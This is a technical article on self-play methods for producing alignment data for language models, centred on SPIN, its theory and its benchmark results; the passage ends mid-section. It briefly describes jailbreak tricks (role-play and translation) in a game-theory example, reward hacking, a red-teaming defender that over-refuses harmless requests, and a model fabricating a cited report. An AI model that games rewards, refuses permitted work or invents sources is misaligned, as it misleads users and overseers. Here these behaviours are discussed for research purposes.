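# Self-play for generating alignment data for language models: generator-discriminator and attacker-defender designs

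## Background: self-play and the data used to align language models

Self-play trains a model through games against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or opponents that train alongside it. It became famous through board games, above all Go, where it produced programs stronger than any human player. Researchers now apply it to large language models, where the games also produce alignment data, meaning the examples, comparisons and scored outputs that developers use to make a model behave as they intend. Human workers originally supplied this data by writing and ranking answers, but in a self-play scheme much of it comes from records of the games.

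### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. This training alone does not make it an assistant. Given a question, a pretrained model may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for turning GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, into a better-behaved version called InstructGPT. The procedure became the template for much later work.

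Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the model was trained to reproduce them. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. An answer in such a set is called a reference answer, whether a person or another model wrote it.

Next the contractors compared answers. The comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts, and for each one a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better). From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The training rests on an assumption from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

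$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the model towards answers with higher scores. Leaving aside an extra term that protected performance on older benchmarks, the objective is

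$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

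The KL penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model trained hard enough to raise an imperfect score will find answers that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also prevents mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. Reward hacking and mode collapse both recur in self-play.

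Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. But the equation also works in reverse, with the reward written in terms of the model:

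$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model, $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$:

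$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. DPO needs a frozen copy of the starting model and a set of preference pairs, but no sampling during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

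### Why human labels are the bottleneck

Reinforcement learning was the only InstructGPT stage that needed no new human labels, but it still used prompts written by people and a reward model trained on labellers' rankings. DPO removes the reward model but still needs preference pairs. The labels clearly helped, since contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Collecting them took a lot of work. Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

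In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a survey of methods that reduce human labelling, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that relying on human labels becomes harder as models improve. When a model writes better than an ordinary annotator, developers need a more expensive annotator to write useful reference answers. When people cannot check the model's work, their preferences are no longer a reliable guide. Many developers instead copy answers from a stronger model, but that model's ability then limits the new model's. Self-play is attractive because it seems to escape the limits of both annotators and stronger models, an expectation that comes largely from Go.

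### What made self-play work in Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. Its single neural network took in a board position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, a search procedure (Monte Carlo tree search) used the network to run 1,600 simulations and produced better move probabilities than the network's own. The program played both sides to the end of the game, scored the final board as a win or a loss (+1 or −1), and stored each position with the search's probabilities and the winner. The network was then trained to predict those probabilities and the winner from the position. The improved network made the search stronger, which improved the next round of games.

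Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

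Several features of Go made this possible. The program had the complete, fixed rules, so it could list the legal moves in any position and simulate their results. A short piece of code can also determine exactly who won by counting the board. Human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the territories are settled, so the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training instead.

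Finally, self-play always provided an opponent at the right level. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what an opponent adds with a solitaire game in which a player lays black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. There is a limit to what anyone can learn from this game, but adding a second player turns it into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an environment full of agents at a learner's own level has the right difficulty for that learner, whatever the level is.

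Search also contributed to the program's strength. In a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A 200-point gap means the higher-rated player has a 75% chance of winning.

Of these conditions, open-ended language tasks readily supply only the opponent, since a model can always play against a copy of itself. A conversation about a failing marriage has no defined legal moves or end point, and no program can calculate which of two answers gave better advice. Self-play transfers more directly to mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier self-play in which a model sets its own tasks had kept to such checkable ones, and instead has the model write a grading rubric along with each task. *GameSmith*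 (2026) stays with zero-sum games, where the reward is the outcome of play and the model that proposes the games cannot manipulate it. Both approaches have drawbacks, because a rubric reintroduces a proxy for judgement that a player can exploit, and a game with exact rules may reward something no user asked for.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and the GAN

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. For example, an attacker might try to make a chatbot produce forbidden text by either wrapping the request in a role-play or translating it into a rare language. The defender can guard against only one of these tricks at a time. Each entry below is an invented probability that the attack succeeds, which is the attacker's payoff. The defender's payoff is the negative of that number.

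| | Defender guards against role-play | Defender guards against translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses role-play | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker uses translation | 1/2 | 0 |

No single cell is stable. If the defender guards against role-play, the attacker switches to translation; the defender then guards against translation, the attacker returns to role-play, and the cycle repeats. Play is stable only if both players choose at random between their options, with the right probabilities. Suppose the defender guards against role-play two-thirds of the time and the attacker uses role-play one-third of the time. The attack then succeeds one-third of the time, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. As *Game of GANs* (2021) recounts, von Neumann proved that in finite two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium strategies are also the minimax ones, so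 the defender's mixed strategy minimizes the highest success rate the attacker can achieve.

The example also shows two limits of the idea. A third of the attacks still succeed at equilibrium, so reaching it does not guarantee safety. If mode collapse leaves the attacker using only role-play, the defender will learn to guard against role-play alone and remain vulnerable to the other trick.

The best-known game of this type in machine learning is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed for data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. They play

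$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is now a real sample. The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real data, the second when it rejects the generator's output. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between them, with one or more updates for the discriminator and then one for the generator.

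For any fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)/(p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Against that discriminator, the generator does best when $p_g$ equals $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes players of unlimited capacity. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), alternating updates with real neural networks can cycle or stop at points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of mode collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. They also recommended that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ in practice, because the original objective gives too weak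 a signal early in training. With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the strict minimax version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse.

A GAN can be trained without anyone judging whether a sample is good, because the training program records which samples came from the data. As a result, a sample counts as good only if it resembles the data. Cao and colleagues point out that reference answers to open-ended questions are sometimes mediocre, and a generator trained to match them cannot learn to produce better ones.

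### Two families of schemes for language models

Generator-discriminator schemes for language models use this structure. A generator writes answers, and a discriminator distinguishes good or reference answers from the generator's. In SPIN, where a model learns to tell its own answers from reference answers, the log-ratio inside the DPO loss serves as the discriminator, so no separate network is needed. Other schemes use a reward model or a language model with a grading prompt. Cao and colleagues warn that keeping the discriminator fixed throughout training makes reward hacking more likely, which is the argument for updating it together with the generator.

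In attacker-defender schemes, one player is rewarded when the other fails. The failure can be harmless, as in Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which the attacker tries to get the defender to say a secret word. In red-teaming games, the attacker writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from the defender, which is a failure developers worry about.

Cao and colleagues' survey divides self-play differently, into "generator-discriminator" and "debate". It places both Adversarial Taboo and the red-teaming games under debate, defined as two or more adversarial generators with one discriminator. This label can mislead, because debate in the narrower sense has models argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can reach the right verdict, whereas an attacker in a red-teaming game only needs the other player to make a mistake. "Attacker" and "defender" describe the incentives better, although these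 games still need some way to decide when the defender has failed.

Any scheme in either family needs a way to decide the outcome. In Go the rules decide it, and in a GAN the known origin of each sample does. A red-teaming game may rely on another model to judge what is harmful, and a player can learn to exploit that model's judgments.

Self-play systems differ in what they take from outside the game. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, a scoring convention and the symmetries of the board. A language model is pretrained, and often fine-tuned on human answers, before self-play begins, and its prompts and judge may bring in further human labels. A claim that a scheme works without human data therefore needs checking against each of these sources.

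Researchers tested AlphaGo Zero on Go, the game it was trained to play. A chatbot trained through a game such as Taboo has to be tested on other tasks, because winning the game isn't the purpose of the training. In a red-teaming game that counts only harmful outputs, a defender can win every round by refusing every request, and only a test with harmless requests will reveal the over-refusal.

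## SPIN: training a model to tell its own answers from reference answers

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) takes a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and trains it further on the same dataset through a game. Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed it in January 2024 in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They had noticed that a fine-tuned model's answers remain worse than the reference answers it learned from, even after more fine-tuning. In one example, a prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer notes a lack of current data and names buses as the traditional choice. The fine-tuned model replied that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it probably made up.

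Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference answers, but its loss has no term for the answers the model itself generates. SPIN adds a term that treats these answers as examples to move away from.

### From two players to one loss

SPIN runs in rounds. A round starts with a model $\pi_t$ and a set of prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$, which follow a distribution $p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)$. The current model plays the generator and writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt. The discriminator is a function $f$ that assigns a number to every answer, ideally a high one to reference answers and a low one to the generator's. Chen and colleagues begin with a discriminator that makes the average gap as large as possible:

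$$f_{t+1} = \arg\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of functions from which the discriminator may come. This objective has no upper limit, since the discriminator can always gain by pushing the scores of generated answers further towards minus infinity. They therefore pass the gap through the logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out once the gap is large:

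$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The next generator should write answers that this discriminator scores highly, without moving too far from the current model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\big]$$

Apart from the symbols, this is the reinforcement-learning objective from InstructGPT. The discriminator's score stands in for the reward, the previous round's model stands in for the SFT model, and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. It has the same kind of exact solution:

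$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}f_{t+1}(x,y)\Big)$$

For an arbitrary discriminator this solution is of little practical use, because there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues get round the difficulty by restricting the discriminator. They admit only functions of the form

$$f_\theta(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

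where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. An answer now scores above zero if the new weights make it more probable than the old weights did. Substituting the best discriminator of this form into the solution for $\hat\pi$ cancels both $\lambda$ and $\pi_t$, and what remains is $\hat\pi = \pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$. The weights that discriminate best are already the weights of the ideal next generator, so the generator needs no training step of its own. A whole round comes down to minimising one loss:

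$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of a round, the two models are identical, so every score is zero and each pair of answers contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the reference answer gains probability relative to the generated one.

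*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper about a software toolkit for aligning models, describes the steps of the procedure. The developer freezes a copy of the model, has the copy answer every prompt in the fine-tuning set, marks the reference answer as "chosen" and the copy's answer as "rejected", and trains the model on these pairs. After each round, the developer replaces the frozen weights with the trained ones and generates new answers for the next round.

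### How SPIN differs from DPO

With the logistic loss, the SPIN formula is the DPO loss, but the two methods label their data differently. DPO uses pairs of answers in which a person or a model has picked the better one. SPIN labels the reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser without comparing them, even when the model's answer is better.

SPIN also gets its rejected answers from a different source than the DPO model Chen and colleagues compared it with. That model, from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), was trained on preference pairs from a fixed collection in which four language models had answered each prompt and GPT-4 had rated the answers. Those answers might contain mistakes that the model in training would never make. SPIN's rejected answers come from the model itself, and each round replaces at least some of them, so they reflect its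 current mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also note that DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose between answers, whereas SPIN starts from a distance between two distributions and needs no theory of preference. They add that DPO in its original form is a single pass over a dataset, while SPIN is iterative by design. SPIN also works in principle with other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$, and resembles DPO only when the loss is logistic.

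### Where the process can stop

Theorem 5.2 of the SPIN paper concerns the point at which further rounds change nothing. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the weights reproduces $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ exactly. Under these assumptions:

- If $\pi_t$ equals $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, the current weights are a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda \ge 0$.
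- If $\pi_t$ differs from $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current weights are not a global minimum.

The proof uses the fact that reference answers and generated answers are interchangeable when the model matches the data. Any discriminator that produces a gap of $z$ on a pair produces $-z$ when the roles are swapped, and both orders are equally likely. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of leaving the model unchanged.

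For the other half, Chen and colleagues compare leaving the model alone with jumping straight to $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. At $\lambda=0$ the two have the same loss, $\ell(0)$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the loss of the jump changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_{\mathrm{data}}\|\pi_t] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_t\|p_{\mathrm{data}}]\Big)$$

Both divergences are positive when the distributions differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so for a small enough $\lambda$ the jump has the lower loss.

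In short, training with a suitable $\lambda$ stops only when the model matches the data. The theorem does not establish that the model ever gets there. For that one has to know the path, and Theorem 5.4 gives it for the logistic loss, on the further assumption that each round reaches the exact global minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

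The formula is derived from the best discriminator. If its form is unrestricted, this discriminator scores each answer by $\log(p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_t)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Setting this equal to $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ and solving for $\pi_{t+1}$ gives the update. The update raises the probability of answers that the model produces too rarely and lowers it for those produced too often, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the step.

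### A worked example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference data contain A 80% of the time (odds of 4:1), and the model starts at 50% (1:1). Each round changes the model's odds of A from $o_t$ to $o_{t+1} = o_t\,(4/o_t)^{1/\lambda}$. The table gives the probability of A after each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
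| $\lambda = 2$ | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |

With $\lambda=1$, the model matches the data distribution after one round and stays there. With $\lambda=2$, it gradually approaches 0.8. With $\lambda=0.5$, it overshoots to odds of 16:1, overcorrects back to 1:1, and repeats this cycle forever.

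Each round multiplies the model's distance from the data, measured in log odds, by $1-1/\lambda$, however many answers there are. The distance shrinks only if $\lambda$ is greater than one half. Below that value, every overshoot is larger than the one before. Chen and colleagues remark that the process "naturally converges" to the data distribution, but their formula makes this conditional on $\lambda$. They do recommend raising $\lambda$ as the model gets close, for stability.

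*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of convergence proof. It treats SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics and reinforcement learning in which a learner is trained to match an expert's behaviour while a reward function is trained to tell the two apart. For the linear loss, it shows that the players approach an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. However, the guarantee covers the average of the models from all rounds, while a developer uses the last one. It also requires bounded scores, which SPIN does not enforce, and a KL coefficient that grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the steps must be smaller when more rounds are planned.

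### Why real training does not follow the formula

The experiments used values of $\lambda$ at which the idealised update would behave badly. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1 and raised it to 5.0 for the last round (the appendix, which lists these values, calls it $\beta$). At 0.1, each round would multiply the distance from the data by −9. The model in the example would go from even odds to more than a million to one in favour of A ($4^{10}$), and then to far longer odds against A. At 5.0, a round would close only a fifth of the distance. Yet benchmark scores rose steadily while $\lambda$ was 0.1.

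The formula assumes that the same answer appears as the reference in some pairs and as the generated answer in others. In the example, A is the reference answer and B the generated one in 40% of the pairs, and the reverse is true in 10%. The reverse pairs penalise a discriminator that scores A too far above B. The best gap between the two scores is $\log(0.4/0.1) = \log 4$, so the discriminator recovers the true ratio.

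Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the same text almost never appears twice, so an answer almost never occurs both as a reference and as a generated answer. Without reverse pairs to limit the gap, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and has no finite optimum. How far the model moves then depends on the training schedule. Chen and colleagues made two passes through the data in each round, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, cut to $10^{-7}$ for the last two rounds.

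Tunstall and colleagues saw the same thing with DPO, using the same loss, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same peak learning rate. After one pass through the preference data, their model ranked the training pairs perfectly. This is severe overfitting by the usual standard, but their best chat model was trained for three passes. In SPIN, Li and colleagues saw the gradient start near $10^4$ and fall to about $10^{-4}$, one sign of the instability that later versions of the method try to fix.

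A small coefficient is also less harmful than the example suggests because real answers are long. A score gap of 3 reduces the logistic loss to about 0.05. With $\lambda=0.1$, reaching that gap requires the difference of log-probabilities to change by 30. Spread over two answers of 300 tokens each, this change is 0.05 per token, or a shift of about 5% in each token's probability.

Training also differed from the theory because, from the second round on, Chen and colleagues combined the previous round's generated answers with the new ones. Half of the rejected answers therefore came from an older generator than the one in the formula.

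### The experiment

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on a dialogue dataset called UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset, using only the opening exchange of each conversation, and ran four rounds (numbered 0 to 3 in the paper). The first round had 50,000 pairs, and each later round had 100,000. They estimated that the whole run would take about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate answers.

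The main measure was the average score across the six tests on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The table also shows the two tests whose scores changed most, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8k (mathematical word problems), and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| | Leaderboard average | Gain over previous round | TruthfulQA | GSM8k | MT-Bench |
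|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 43.73 | 26.76 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 54.90 | 38.97 | not given |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | | 55.19 | 33.43 | not given |

These results date from 2024 and come from a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. They show that SPIN could produce further gains from a dataset on which ordinary fine-tuning had stalled. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model for another pass over UltraChat200k, its average score fell to 57.23.

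The improvement was uneven. TruthfulQA and GSM8k account for nearly four-fifths of the gain in the average, while scores on MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) ended slightly lower than they began. Tunstall and colleagues point out that the leaderboard does not directly test the quality of a chat model's conversation. They also warn that GPT-4, the grader in MT-Bench, tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output.

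The gains may have shrunk because the model was approaching its limit, as Chen and colleagues infer, but they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth for rounds 3 and 4 and raised the KL coefficient fiftyfold for round 4. Either adjustment would make the model change less, so the last gain of 0.19 points is weak evidence of how much it had left to learn.

The SPIN paper also argues that new rounds are necessary, because extra passes through the first round's data never matched the performance of round 2. But round 2 also had twice as many pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a new opponent.

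#### The comparison with DPO

The DPO model in the table started from the same fine-tuned model as SPIN and was trained on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4. SPIN scored half a point lower than DPO after one round and higher after two. By round 4, SPIN led by 1.85 points, half of them from GSM8k, though DPO still scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA.

The evidence on chat quality is thinner. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as comparable to the preference-trained model on MT-Bench, but their table of MT-Bench scores omits that model. Tunstall and colleagues had reported 7.34 for theirs, well above SPIN's best score of 6.78. They had also reported 6.64 for a model fine-tuned on UltraChat for one pass. SPIN's starting model was made with the same recipe but scored 5.94 in the later paper. Because the baseline scores differ this much, we can't tell from the two sets of scores which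 method produces the better chatbot.

#### A later replication

Li and colleagues ran SPIN again in 2026 as a baseline for a method of their own. They used two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and a version of Mistral-7B, with 50,000 UltraChat samples, three rounds and five random seeds. Averaged over their four benchmarks, SPIN after three rounds and plain supervised fine-tuning came out almost level:

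| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 |

This result does not refute the original one. The four benchmarks leave out TruthfulQA and GSM8k, where most of the earlier gains appeared, and the original experiment started with a model that had already learned what it could from ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat. Still, this result gives no reason to expect the five-point gain of 2024 on a newer model.

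### Where the reference answers came from

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to make a weak model strong without additional human-annotated data or feedback from a stronger model. The claim is true in a narrow sense, because SPIN used no preference labels, reward model or judge, and all 50,000 prompts and reference answers came from a dataset the model had already trained on.

SPIN needs reference answers, which are its only source of information about what a good answer looks like. The derivation calls them human responses throughout, but in the experiment ChatGPT wrote them. They came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.5 million dialogues introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In each dialogue, one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another replied. ChatGPT also generated most of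 the material for the opening lines, starting from 30 broad topics and working down to subtopics and individual questions. People wrote the instructions for these steps, and some dialogues discuss passages taken from the web.

Tunstall and colleagues identify the model as GPT-3.5-turbo. They filtered the collection down to the 200,000 dialogues used here, and they call training on these dialogues "distilled" supervised fine-tuning, meaning that a smaller model learns from the output of a more capable one. SPIN on the same data is also distillation, because the discriminator learned to tell a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from those of GPT-3.5-turbo, and each round moved the smaller model towards the larger one. GPT-3.5-turbo had itself been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so human preferences indirectly shaped the target.

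Neither the SPIN model nor the DPO model it was compared with used preference labels from people. The DPO model learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and then from GPT-4's ratings, while the SPIN model made further use of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. Needing only one of these sources is a real advantage for SPIN. But the experiment does not show that a model can improve without a stronger one, or how well SPIN would work with answers written by people.

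The sample answers in the paper also give some idea of what the model learned. In one example, the model is told that visitors should sign in at an address in Bonn and that there is a lecture hall at the old site of the Mathematical Institute, and is asked whether these are the same place. The starting model and the round 1 model wrongly answered yes, while the round 2 model correctly answered no.

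Another prompt is about how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The reference answer is a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data, followed by a recommendation to consult official sources. The model opened with almost the same disclaimer after both round 1 and round 3, but after round 3 it went on to give a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC. Chen and colleagues do not say whether such a report exists. The discriminator could not have detected a made-up report, because its score measures only how closely an answer resembles the reference data. A disclaimer can therefore raise the score even if the sentences after it are false.

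### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits the model's performance. This limit follows from their first theorem, because the loss is at its minimum once the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers and the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Supervised fine-tuning has its minimum at the same point, so SPIN is a different way to reach that limit but cannot exceed it.

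The ceiling can matter well before the model reaches it. Reference answers vary in quality, and a model whose answers are worse on average will still beat some of them. On those prompts, SPIN trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Li and colleagues object that the training signal becomes ambiguous or wrong when the two answers are about equally good or the model's is better. The share of such prompts should grow as the model improves.

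In SPIN, the model can win only by producing answers that resemble the same 50,000 reference answers. AlphaGo Zero, which Chen and colleagues cite as an inspiration, did not have this limit, because a program can win at Go without playing like a human expert.

To improve further, the model needs information that the reference answers do not contain. Chen and colleagues suggest a target distribution that changes over time, but leave it to future work. They did try a new source of judgement by training the round 4 model with DPO on the GPT-4 preference pairs. The leaderboard average rose from 63.16 to 64.05 and the TruthfulQA score from 54.90 to 60.07.

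## Later versions of SPIN and the instability they try to cure

SPIN's average score rose in all four rounds of the original experiment. Later researchers, who ran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods, mostly saw its average score peak and then fall. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by overlapping teams, each ran five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples. They started from the fine-tuned Zephyr model used in the original experiment and from Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran four rounds on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. The averages below cover different sets of tests, except for the two rows from the same paper, which cover the same set.

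| | Starting model | Before SPIN | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *SPACE* | Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 48.25 (round 3) | 47.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, *SPACE* | Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 (round 3) | 48.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* | Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 41.14 (round 3) | 40.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* | Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 (round 1) | 42.32 |
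| Li and colleagues, *Team-Based* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.61 (round 4) | 57.61 |

The declines are small, and scores on single tests vary much more. The two Wang papers list identical SPIN scores for Zephyr after round 3 on all eight tests they share. After round 5, however, their scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length, are 11.75 and 22.88. That difference changes a ten-test average by 1.1 points, so a lead of a point or two from a single run is weak evidence.

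### How the loss can fall while the reference answer becomes less likely

SPIN scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since the previous round, and its loss depends only on the gap between the reference answer's score and the generated answer's. Suppose a model gives the reference answer a probability of 10%, its own answer 30%, and all other answers combined 60%. The table shows two possible results of a round with $\lambda=1$.

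| | Reference answer | Generated answer | All other answers | SPIN loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.693 |
| Result A | 20% | 4% | 76% | 0.065 |
| Result B | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.065 |

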